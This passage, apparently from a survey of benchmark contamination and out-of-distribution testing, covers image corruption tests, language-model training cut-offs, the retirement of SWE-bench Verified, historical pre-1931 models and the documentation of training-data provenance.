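Whether ImageNet-C is still out-of-distribution depends on a model's training data, which varies from paper to paper. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) uses it with models trained on ImageNet-100, a smaller version of ImageNet, for which the corruptions are still largely new. *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (2026) also uses it to test distribution shift, but with models trained on web images and text. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) credits large-scale pretraining with "inherent robustness benefits". The experiments with drawings suggest that the pretraining data may instead have contained similar distortions, a possibility such comparisons need to rule out.

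Many of the corruptions have become weak tests for CLIP. *SwordBench* (2026) found that only Gaussian noise and shot noise reliably lowered its accuracy across different versions of the model. It tested them at the fourth level of severity because the fifth often hid the object altogether.

New image styles can also enter the training data indirectly. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) started with 20 real photographs per category and used an image generator to make more training pictures, with prompts that named styles such as clip art and sketches. Accuracy on those styles rose considerably, and the paper describes the target data as completely unseen. The classifier had not trained on the test images, but it had trained on imitations of their styles, which the generator must have learned from its own training data. To know what was new to the classifier, one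 would need the generator's training data too.

LAION-C may lose its novelty in the same way. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on it, but the code is public. *Back to Source* (2026) already uses LAION-C's distortions to test models that keep adapting while in use. A mosaic distortion may no longer be new to such a model by the thousandth image.

Some tests are unfamiliar because of their subject rather than any damage to the picture. *MicroCLIP* (2026) presents a model trained on microscope images of cells. It scored 67.7% on combinations of cell type and structure that were missing from its training data, while the best general-purpose model scored 5.1%. Only the combinations were new to MicroCLIP, but the general-purpose models did almost as badly on ordinary images from the same collection, so the whole field was probably unfamiliar to them. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal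 Domain Generalization?* (2026) found a similar contrast with video. General models performed very well when the visual style changed, but the best of them recognised only 39.7% of detailed kitchen actions filmed from the cook's point of view, compared with 59.8% for a model with ordinary training on the task.

Testers can look for such gaps before they collect any images. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) counted words in LAION's captions. "Black" alone appeared in 3.2% of them, but all the language about time it searched for appeared in only about 0.2% because people seldom write that a photograph shows the moment before a game. A count like this can suggest which kinds of question a model has had little chance to learn to answer, though it misses anything in the pictures that the captions omit.

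Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, propose to stop defining "out-of-distribution" by the training data and to use human difficulty instead. Their score for a distortion is

Δ = (l_distorted − l_clean) / s_clean,

where each l is people's average accuracy on a log-odds scale and s_clean is the standard deviation for undistorted images. They sorted distortions into four levels, the last of which reduces people to guessing. This gives a fair scale for comparing models with people, and a reason to drop pictures that nobody can recognise. It doesn't replace the older definition, because the score would be the same for a model trained on a million foggy photographs and one trained on none.

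### Whether the model works and whether the test was new

A company that uses CLIP may not care whether the training data already contained the kinds of images used in the test. If its customers send blurred photographs, it wants a model that can handle them, and training on blurred photographs is a sensible way to get one. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes critics with a related complaint, that ImageNet-C underestimates robustness in many applications because it assumes a model has no information about a corruption even after encountering it repeatedly. A camera with a scratched lens, for instance, produces the same flaw in every picture, and a model could adjust to it.

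The objection is right about conditions that the company can list in advance. The test should contain realistic versions of those conditions, whether or not the training data did too. Familiar kinds of damage can still cause failures. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) found that noise, blur, weather and digital effects lowered the scores of models that handle images and text. The individual test pictures must still be absent from the training data, or the score may partly reflect memory.

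The novelty of a test condition matters when the company wants to predict performance in conditions it can't list. A good score in fog is evidence about dust or smoke only if the model wasn't trained on fog. Novelty also matters to anyone choosing between training methods, since they may credit a method for good results that came from the data.

Suppose a museum wants to sort its drawings with a CLIP model trained on a random sample of the web. The model gets about 40% of renditions right, and for this purpose it doesn't matter how it learned to. If the museum later adds X-ray images of its paintings, the 40% is a poor guide to how the model will do on them. The 17.8% from the model trained on photographs is a better warning of how badly a model can do on an unfamiliar style, but it can't predict the result, which depends on how much the new style has in common with those in the training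 data.

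## Language models tested on material from after their training data

A language model learns to predict the next word by training on an enormous collection of text, most of it from the web. If test questions are on the web, they can end up in that collection along with their answers. Researchers call this contamination, and the term also covers near copies of the questions. A model's score on a contaminated test partly measures its memory of the test material.

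The surest way to rule out contamination is to search the training text, but most developers don't publish theirs. Testers can instead use questions written after a model's cut-off date, the date at which its training text ends, because those questions can't be in that text. They need to know only that date rather than trillions of words, so this is the most common way to obtain unseen material for language models. The hospital studies used later records to reveal changes in patients and software, whereas here the later date mainly guarantees that the question is new.

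Dates also provide a basic test for contamination. If A is the share of correct answers, then

drop = A(items published before the cut-off) − A(items published after it).

A large drop in a model's score on questions from after its training data suggests that it had memorised some of the older questions, but the newer ones could also be harder. Comparing models with different cut-offs helps to tell which. Suppose one model's training text ends in June 2024 and another's in June 2025. If the questions get harder in January 2025, both models' scores will fall from that month. If memorisation is the cause, the first model's score will fall after June 2024 and the second's after June 2025.

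### Why a stated cut-off is only approximate

Companies usually give a single cut-off date for each model. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) compared how well models predicted successive versions of the same source, and found that a model's knowledge often stopped at a very different date from the reported one, and at different dates for different sources. One reason is that web collections contain many old copies of pages, so text gathered in 2023 may be several years out of date.

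In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 2, and an algorithm searched for dates when the average score suddenly fell.

| Model | Cut-off according to the company | Cut-off according to the model | Dates at which the score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
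| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | – | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | – | February 2023, May 2024 |

By the date of the events in the questions, Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the model's main training text ended in early 2023 and that later training added a smaller amount of newer text. Another possibility is that the web contains more about older events, because people keep writing about an event for years. Refusals also lower the scores. Grok-4 declined to answer 77% of the questions about the most recent events, and developers can train a model to refuse such questions even if it knows the answers.

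A training cutoff date estimated from a model's answers can be too early for a tester's purposes. GPT-OSS-120B did much worse on questions about events after September 2023, but its training text may have run to July 2024. A question from early 2024 could be in that text even though the model answers few questions about the period correctly.

Developers also train models on example instructions and conversations after the main stage, and these may be newer. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) covers both stages with one indicator for each test item r,

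t_r = max(t_r^pre, t_r^ift),

where t_r^pre is 1 if the item is in the main training text, t_r^ift is 1 if it is in the instruction data, and each is otherwise 0. The item is new to the model only if t_r is 0. The date that matters to a tester is thus the latest date of any text from any stage.

A question written after a model's training data ends may still have an answer from before then. Pęzik and colleagues had a language model draft questions from news stories. One draft was about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, and another, from April 2022, was about which horse had won the previous year's Grand National. They checked all 8,415 drafts by hand and kept about a fifth. The same can happen in mathematics and programming, where a new contest problem may be a well-known one with different names and numbers.

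### GSM1k, a new version of an old arithmetic test

Testers can also write new questions to match an old test. In 2021 OpenAI published GSM8k, a set of 8,500 school arithmetic problems, and by mid-2024 the top models were solving over 95% of them. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) hired people to write 1,205 similar problems without AI help. They called the new set GSM1k and kept it private.

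A lower score on GSM1k is evidence of contamination only if the two sets are equally hard. The researchers asked for problems with the same range of solution steps as in GSM8k. A second group of people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded those on which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed all the checks, and the researchers then selected 1,205 so that the answers were about as large as GSM8k's. They compared the finished sets in three ways:

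- Nineteen people tried to pick out one new problem from among four old ones. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, on average 4.07 old ones or 4.36 new ones.
- Two models trained only on text from before 2021, and so before GSM8k, did about equally well on both sets.

So few people took part in the timed comparison that the difference of 0.29 problems could easily be chance, and the new set could be slightly harder.

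The worst models scored 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8k's. The Phi and Mistral families had lower scores on the new problems at almost every model size, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8k's test problems tended to have larger drops (Spearman's r² = 0.36), as one would expect if they had memorised some of it. But memorisation accounted for only part of their performance. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on the new problems and still solved more than half of them.

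Mistral Large was the only model in its family whose score did not drop on the new problems. It seems unlikely that Mistral had removed the test problems only from its largest model's training data. Zhang and colleagues therefore think that a strong enough model can solve new problems just as well whether or not it has seen the old ones. If so, a model can be contaminated without showing a drop.

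A test is hard to keep private when the models are closed, because testers have to send the questions to the companies' servers. Zhang and colleagues held back a few problems in case the others leaked. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, after which it could no longer serve as a hidden test for new models.

### LiveCodeBench and the problem with before-and-after tests

*LiveCodeBench* (2024) kept adding new programming problems so that testers could score each model on problems published after the model's training data ended. Some models did clearly worse on these than on older problems, and some also appeared to have overfitted to HumanEval, an older public set of Python exercises.

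The drop in scores on newer material depends on how testers write the questions. For *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) collected mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025 and had a language model turn theorems from 1,098 of them into 1,643 problems. They gave these to eight models with training cut-offs between October 2023 and January 2025, without web search. If the models had memorised the older papers, they should have done worse on problems from the newer ones. In physics, all eight did better on the newer problems, by 0.4 to 5.9 percentage points.

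The researchers then blanked out important words in the abstracts of 400 of these papers. On this test, three models scored 0.7, 1.5 and 2.3 points lower on papers from after their cut-offs. Three other models lost between 3.5 and 5.3 points on abstracts from an earlier collection. When the researchers had a language model rewrite LiveCodeBench's problems without changing the solutions, the drop on LiveCodeBench also disappeared.

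Their explanation is that models remember wording. A model that has read an abstract can fill in its blanks, but a problem derived from a theorem looks nothing like the original text. This makes rewritten problems more useful for measuring mathematical ability, since memory of the paper does little to raise the score. However, the absence of a drop in scores on such problems is very weak evidence about what the training data contained.

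The smaller drops are weak evidence for this. With about 2,000 blanks, five in each of 400 abstracts, chance alone could produce a difference of a few points. The gains in physics are odd, because not having seen a paper can't help a model. The later problems were probably a little easier, which could have hidden a small effect of memory.

Newer benchmarks still use such checks. *InteractBench* (2026), a set of contest problems that hide some of the information a program needs, checks six models this way, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. It gives each model's average score on all problems from a given year onwards. The scores changed gradually as the starting year changed, with no "cliff" that would suggest the models had memorised problems.

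But averaging over all later years smooths out sudden drops. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems from each year between 2020 and 2023 and 40% from 2024 and 2025, with equally many problems in every year. The averages over year Y and later, for Y = 2020 to 2024, are 53%, 52%, 50%, 47% and 40%. The 20-point drop now looks like a gradual decline. Plotting each year separately would show the drop clearly, if there are enough problems per year.

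### OpenAI abandons SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the problem was fixed, and it passes if its fix satisfies automatic tests that it can't see. Model developers routinely reported their results when they released a new model.

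On 23 February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the SWE-bench Verified benchmark and advised others to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons: many of the automatic tests reject correct repairs, and models had seen some of the tasks in training.

The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct repair doesn't need. For example, one set of tests used a function called "get_annotation", a name not specified in the task, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests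 checked for things that weren't included in the task, such as the repair of two further bugs.

The 59.4% applies to a sample chosen for its difficulty, so the share among all 500 tasks is probably much lower. Still, the 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed only those would score about 84%, not far above the record.

OpenAI looked for memorised tasks by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 could see the original repair and had up to 15 turns to draw out details, while another model checked that it hadn't given too much away. All three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did both when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model remembered, so the results show contamination but not how much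 it raised the models' scores.

The same task can have both faulty tests, which lower scores, and contamination, which raises them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter named "edit_only", which the task description didn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter had appeared in about version 4.1 of Django, the software the task involved. Passing such a task is better evidence of memory than of programming skill. A model trained on clean data wouldn't have this advantage, but it would fail the task because of the faulty tests.

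OpenAI recommended a newer set of tasks, SWE-bench Pro, for now. The same search found some contamination there too, but less often, and no model reproduced a complete repair word for word. OpenAI also plans to rely more on privately written tests such as GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results. These tests are expensive, but their tasks stay unpublished and their grading doesn't rely on rigid automatic tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page about the benchmark.

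### Models with public training text

OpenAI had to work out what other companies' models had been trained on from the models' answers. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it has learned, but these don't include the training text. Testers also can't search for a test question in the summaries of training data that European law requires. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the full training text of its OLMo models, so testers can search it for their questions.

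OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, introduced, searches in the other direction, from a model's answer back to the training text. It works in three steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training text.
2. It retrieves the documents that contain them.
3. It ranks these documents by how relevant they are, using BM25, a standard search formula that gives more weight to rare words.

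For the first step, the program uses a suffix array so that it doesn't have to read trillions of words each time, which would take far too long. A suffix array is a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. To find a phrase, the program checks the middle of the list, keeps the half that could contain the phrase, and repeats. Searching a trillion positions takes about 40 repetitions, because 2⁴⁰ is roughly a trillion.

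A match proves that the words are in the training text, but not that the model produced them because of that document. Many documents may contain the same phrase, and a model can also assemble a common phrase without having memorised it. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on answers by OLMo-2-32B to moral questions. Of the words that matched training documents, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision itself. The matches therefore say little about why the model decided as it did. (The decision is presumably also the shortest part, so it had few words to match.)

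Finding no match is weak evidence too, because OLMoTrace looks only for exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match and leaves short fragments that occur in many programs. For snippets longer than 15 tokens (words or parts of words), OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did. A tester could likewise miss an exam question that had been translated or reworded.

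To show that a document caused a model's answer, researchers would have to retrain the model without that document and compare the results, as they did when they left out the strongest storms. This is possible in principle when the training text is public, but it is expensive for a large model.

### Language models that stop at a past date

Asking a current model about the 2008 financial crisis doesn't show how well it would have forecast the crisis, because its training data includes accounts of what happened. Telling the model to set that knowledge aside isn't enough. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites a study in which such an instruction still left models 52% short of real ignorance. Disguising the question doesn't always work either. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a language model had to say which of two theories reinterpreted the evidence in a new way.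 It was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% of the time, about chance, with invented ones. But it was right every time about relativity, even with invented names, because the formula (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognisable whatever the symbols are called.

Some researchers train new models only on text from before a chosen date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents Polish models limited to text from before 1918 and lists several earlier projects. ChronoGPT has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, so economists can test forecasts with a model that hasn't been trained on later text. Ranke-4B has cut-offs between 1913 and 1946.

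*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters (learned weights), trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913.

Levine and colleagues describe such models as free of contamination "by construction", but their own model has read some later text. An early version knew about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the final one knows some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Later text gets in by several routes:

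- **Wrong dates.** Some library catalogues date a journal by its first issue. TypewriterLM learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 from later volumes of series that had begun before 1913.
- **Additions to old books.** Modern editors add introductions and footnotes, and libraries add stamps and catalogue entries. One model of 19th-century London English still writes "Digitized by Google".
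- **Transcription.** Modern AI systems read scanned pages more accurately than older software, but they sometimes insert modern facts.
- **Later training.** Levine and colleagues used Claude models to grade Talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it. An early version came out of this training speaking in listicles.

Luo and colleagues tried to keep later knowledge out of their instruction data by building the answers only from words in a historical source passage and a short list of words such as "the" and "this". However, Claude wrote the questions for their first 1,000 examples, which people then checked.

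*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) uses a small language model to filter ordinary instruction data, removing any example with facts that could go out of date. But under the filter's instructions, the statement that React 18 introduced concurrent rendering counts as timeless, because it will always be true. React is a programming tool, and version 18 appeared in 2022, so a model whose training data is meant to end in 2010 shouldn't be trained on this fact. The filter should select examples by when their facts first became known.

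Luo and colleagues measured leakage by asking models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. The table gives the share of events for which a model could add something correct to the description in the question.

| Model | Cut-off | Events before the cut-off | Events after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
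| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The results for later events in the last column mean little without the results for earlier events in the column before it. TimeCapsuleLLM's output showed no knowledge of later events, but it showed almost no knowledge of earlier events either. Talkie's result is more informative because its output showed knowledge of about half of the earlier events and almost none of the later ones.

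The researchers also measured how surprising a model finds the description of an event, in bits per byte:

surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length in bytes,

where P is the probability the model gives to the text. For the historical models, surprise rose around the cut-off and stayed higher. For Llama 3.1, a modern model, it stayed flat. This confirms that the training text mostly stops where it should, but an average over many events can't rule out a few leaked documents.

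### What the historical models can do

Levine and colleagues tested whether a model trained on no text about digital computers can learn to program. They showed models a few Python functions and gave them 100 attempts at each new exercise. The historical models solved a few exercises, and larger ones did better, but every solution was a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. The best solution came from Talkie, which wrote a decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus in an example function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places.

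Talkie has a "modern twin", a model with the same design that was trained with the same amount of computation, but on recent web text. Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference. Poor transcription of Talkie's training texts may explain part of the rest. In a separate experiment, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old texts learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions.

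A test's style can matter as much as its subject. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Luo and colleagues selected its questions about timeless activities such as cooking and fishing, then had a modern language model rewrite them in older English.

| Model | Modern wording | Older wording |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 48.2% | 41.2% |
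| Talkie | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 32.3% | 36.0% |

Two of the historical models improved significantly on the rewritten questions, so the rewriting can't simply have made the questions harder. Each version of the questions is closer to the training data of one group of models than to that of the other, so testing only in modern English makes the historical models look worse at common sense than they are.

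*Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past. On questions of historical knowledge, the conversational version of Talkie scored 22.6 and the much larger modern model Qwen2.5 72B scored 50.2. But Talkie was far better at writing in the style of a given period, with its text off by about 13 years on average, compared with 84 for Qwen's.

### General relativity from the knowledge of 1911

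In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a test for artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human mental abilities). Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as suggesting that researchers train a system only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried something similar with Machina Mirabilis, a model trained on text from before 1900. According to a Chinese newspaper report based on an article in *Nature* (张, 2026, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*), he gave the model a description of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment about a lift that had helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the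 idea of light quanta. Mostly it failed, and imitated the language of old physics books without connecting the phenomena.

This is weak evidence of how a leading modern system would do under the same restriction. Hla's published GPT-1900 models have only 3.29 billion parameters, and even Talkie is small by current standards. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. The available text also has gaps that matter for physics. Talkie and TypewriterLM learned mainly from English, while much of the mathematics behind general relativity first appeared in German, French and Italian, so such a model might fail because it lacked the necessary papers.

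A success would need even more careful checking. A leak rate below 1% is reassuring for general history, but a single later textbook could contain the whole theory. Testers would have to search the training text for the equations as well as for names and dates. They would also need to know which version of the model they were testing. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard GPT-1900 includes some text from after 1900, and only a separate version excludes it.

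The person who asks the questions can also leak knowledge to the model. Someone who knows the answer can pick Einstein's lift from hundreds of thought experiments, which nobody in 1911 could have done with the same confidence. A stricter test would give the model all the puzzles that physicists were discussing at the time and have it select which ones to pursue.

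## What a record of training data should contain

The failures in the earlier cases made sense only to people who knew certain facts about the training data, such as that heart rate had moved to a new code or that a library had dated a journal by its first issue. Researchers often had to piece these facts together afterwards. Developers can spare testers that work by recording, at the time of training, where the data came from and what happened to them.

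### Fields and the questions they answer

| Field | Question it answers | Case where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Do the test records come from the same place, or from the same collection under another name? | An "external" set of chest scans contained both training collections |
| Collection dates | Do the records come from before or after a known change? | The Boston hospital changed its software in 2008 |
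| Site and device | Could the model have learned to recognise the equipment? | The two makes of X-ray machine at Mount Sinai |
| Inclusion rules | Which people or conditions are missing? | The Boston mortality models left out stays under 36 hours |
| Label definition, with any changes | Does a positive case mean the same thing in training and testing? | Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, Michigan from clinical criteria |
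| Preprocessing and code mappings | Does the same measurement reach the model in the same form? | Heart rate moved from code 211 to 220045 |
| Synthetic or altered items | Has the model trained on imitations of the test condition? | Artificial rain in the stop-sign images |
| Duplicates removed | How many separate examples are there, and could copies of test items remain? | Removing repeats halved LAION-400M |
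| Inherited weights | What had the model learned before this training began? | The stop-sign detector started from a truck's network |
| Dataset version and file hashes | Are these exactly the files that the developers used? | MIMIC-IV ends in 2019 in one study and in 2022 in another |
| Model trained on each version | Does this record belong to the model under test? | Only one version of GPT-1900 excludes text from after 1900 |

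Each row of training data should include its source, date, site and device, because a tester needs these values to split or reweight the data. For the other fields, one entry per file is usually enough. Label definitions and code mappings often change during collection, however, so a single entry for ten years of data is likely to be wrong for some of those years. The record should list every version, with the dates and sites to which it applied.

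### A record for an invented sepsis model

In this example, two hypothetical hospitals supplied the data for a model that warns ward staff of sepsis.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Ward sepsis model 2.1, trained on 14 March 2025 on dataset version 5 |
| Source | Electronic records of hospital A (38,200 stays) and hospital B (11,800 stays) |
| Collection dates | Admissions from 1 January 2019 to 30 June 2024; each hospital holds the true dates |
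| Site and device | Hospital A replaced its lactate analyser on 9 May 2022; hospital B used the new type throughout |
| Inclusion rules | First stay of each adult, at least 24 hours long; no maternity patients |
| Label | Sepsis-3 criteria, except at hospital B before 1 January 2021, where billing codes define sepsis |
| Preprocessing | Code mapping 12; lactate in mmol/L; gaps filled with the last known value |
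| Synthetic items | None |
| Duplicates | 412 stays removed because both hospitals had recorded them; exact match on national patient number |
| Inherited weights | Text encoder 1.0, pretrained on hospital A's clinical notes up to 31 December 2024 |
| Files | Three files, listed with their SHA-256 hashes in manifest 5 |
| Not known | Whether the encoder's notes include letters about hospital B's patients |

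At hospital A, the test should include only patients admitted from 2025 onwards who had not been there before, because the text encoder was trained on the hospital's notes from the second half of 2024. A tester who looked only at the collection dates might include patients admitted from July 2024 onwards.

If the model does badly at hospital B, the tester can check the labels before attributing the result to differences in the patients. Until the end of 2020, a stay at hospital B was labelled positive if someone had entered a billing code for sepsis. The model may have learned that definition as well as the clinical one, and may also have learned to tell the hospitals apart. Comparing hospital B's stays from before 2021 with its later ones would help to separate these explanations.

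The last row is there because an empty field can mean either "none" or "nobody checked". In *Transparency-First Medical Language Models*, Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) ask teams to state what they measured, how they measured it and what remains unknown.

### Checking an item against a list of hashes

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and two different files almost certainly give different ones. A hash manifest lists the hashes of all the files or records in a dataset, and it lets a third party look for test items in the training data without reading either:

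1. The developer puts every training record into an agreed format, hashes it and gives the list to the third party.
2. The testers hash their test items in the same way and send only the hashes.
3. The third party looks for hashes that appear in both lists. A match means that the item is in the listed data.

The developer never sees the test items, so they can still serve as verification data.

The developer can also commit to a very long list by publishing a single hash. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left, which is the root of a Merkle tree. Any change to a record changes the root, so the developer can't quietly alter the list later. To show that a record is in a list of a million, the developer supplies the 20 hashes needed to recompute the root from it, since 2²⁰ is about a million. If the list is sorted by hash, the developer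 can also show that an item is absent by producing the two neighbouring entries that its hash would fall between.

A hash reveals nothing about near copies. The notes "Patient febrile, started ceftriaxone" and "Patient febrile, started ceftriaxone today" have unrelated hashes. Yet they share four of their five distinct words, which gives a similarity of 4/5 = 0.8 by the Jaccard measure (shared words divided by all distinct words). Imanov and colleagues measure this kind of overlap with

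L(τ) = (1/n) Σ_i 1[max_k s(i, k) ≥ τ],

where s(i, k) is the similarity of test item i to training item k, n is the number of test items, and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. L(τ) is thus the share of test items with at least one training item as similar as τ. They recommend reporting it at several thresholds, such as 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The pair of notes above would count at the first two but not at the third.

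This scan needs the text of both the training and test sets. Developers can't run it without seeing the hidden test data, and testers can't run it without the training data, so a third party with access to both, or the hospital that holds all the records, has to run it. Even then, like OLMoTrace, a scan for shared words misses translations and thorough rewordings.

Plain hashes don't fully protect patients. Suppose each record held only an age, a sex, a day of admission in a known year and one ICD-10 code. There would be about 100 × 2 × 365 × 68,000 ≈ 5 billion possible records, and a modern graphics card can hash them all within seconds. Anyone with the manifest could match those hashes against it and recover the patients' data. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a secret number, the key, but then only people who hold the key can check an item.

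### Datasheets, PROV and Croissant

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) takes its idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics and recommended uses. A datasheet gives written answers to questions about why a dataset's creators made it, what it contains, how they collected it and what it is suitable for. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes adding a few questions about security.

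PROV is a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) for describing how something came to exist. Its three basic elements are entities (such as a dataset), activities (such as removing duplicates) and agents (the people or programs responsible), and links connect them. In the invented example, model 2.1 "was generated by" a training run, which "used" dataset version 5, which "was generated by" a script that removed 412 stays from version 4. A program can follow these links back from the model to the hospitals' databases.

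Croissant, from the consortium MLCommons, is a format for describing datasets so that software can find and load them. *Croissant* (2024) divides the description into four layers, which cover general information (such as name and version), the source files, the organisation of the records, and their meaning for machine learning. According to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), Croissant extends Schema.org, a vocabulary that search engines use, and leaves the data files unchanged. Version 1.1, which MLCommons (2026) released in February, adopts PROV's model and can describe the origin of a dataset, a file or a single record.

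| Format | Captures well | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Reasons, inclusion rules, what a label means | Row-by-row dates and sites; a program can't easily compare two datasheets |
| PROV | Order of processing steps, versions, who did what | Medical meaning, unless someone adds it; the links can be complete while nobody has defined sepsis |
| Croissant | Files, columns, versions and, since 1.1, origins | Reasons for decisions, unless someone writes them in; which models trained on the data, unless someone links them |

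The formats work best together, and the sepsis record draws on all three. Croissant is already widespread. The ODI, a British institute that promotes open data, counts more than 800,000 datasets with Croissant metadata on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. That figure doesn't show how many of the datasets have metadata describing where the data came from, and a field for the label definition is useful only if someone fills it in.

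### A January 2026 format for clinical language models

Imanov and colleagues combine a datasheet, a model card (a similar document about the model) and a PROV-style history into one package for language models trained on clinical notes. The history covers eight kinds of event, from extracting the notes to releasing the model, and each has a minimum set of details:

- **Extraction:** source system, query, time, filters and a hash of the output.
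- **Labelling:** version of the guidelines, annotators, the rule for settling disagreements, and how often annotators agreed.
- **Splitting:** whether the team split by patient or by admission, the random seed, and the results of the search for near copies.
- **Training:** settings, code version, computing environment and saved versions of the model.

Automatic checks compare the hashes in the record with those of the released files. If someone changes a preprocessing script without updating the record, the hashes no longer match, so the checks show that the record is out of date.

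For missing data, the datasheet also separates fields that don't exist for that type of record from fields that staff left empty. The distinction would have been useful in Boston, where the change of software left the old heart-rate column empty.

Imanov and colleagues score a package by its completeness, C, the share of mandatory fields that are filled in. They want 100% before release and warn that one missing field can matter more than a small drop in C. Another weakness is that a wrong entry counts as much as a correct one, so an entry such as "Sepsis: standard definition" would pass.

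Their demonstration uses 498,000 artificial notes and shows what the package looks like, but not whether it helps people find faults. They describe the model scores as placeholders and the overlap rates as illustrative. The same four overlap rates appear once as shares of the training notes and once as shares of the test notes, although there are more than twice as many training notes as validation and test notes combined. The artificial notes also use ICD-9 codes and drift gradually from 2010 to 2019, while a real American hospital would have switched to ICD-10 in October 2015. A trial on real records that include such a switch would be much more informative.

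### Proving that the record is true

A developer can produce a manifest of training data and then train the model on different data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "proof of training data" as any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a model's weights.

One approach, from earlier work on "proof of learning", is to repeat parts of the training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes how a body that lends out data could use it. The developer saves the model's weights at intervals, along with a list of the items used in between and the state of the training program. The verifier starts from one saved version, trains on the listed items and compares the result with the next saved version. If the two differ by more than a set amount, the verifier rejects the proof.

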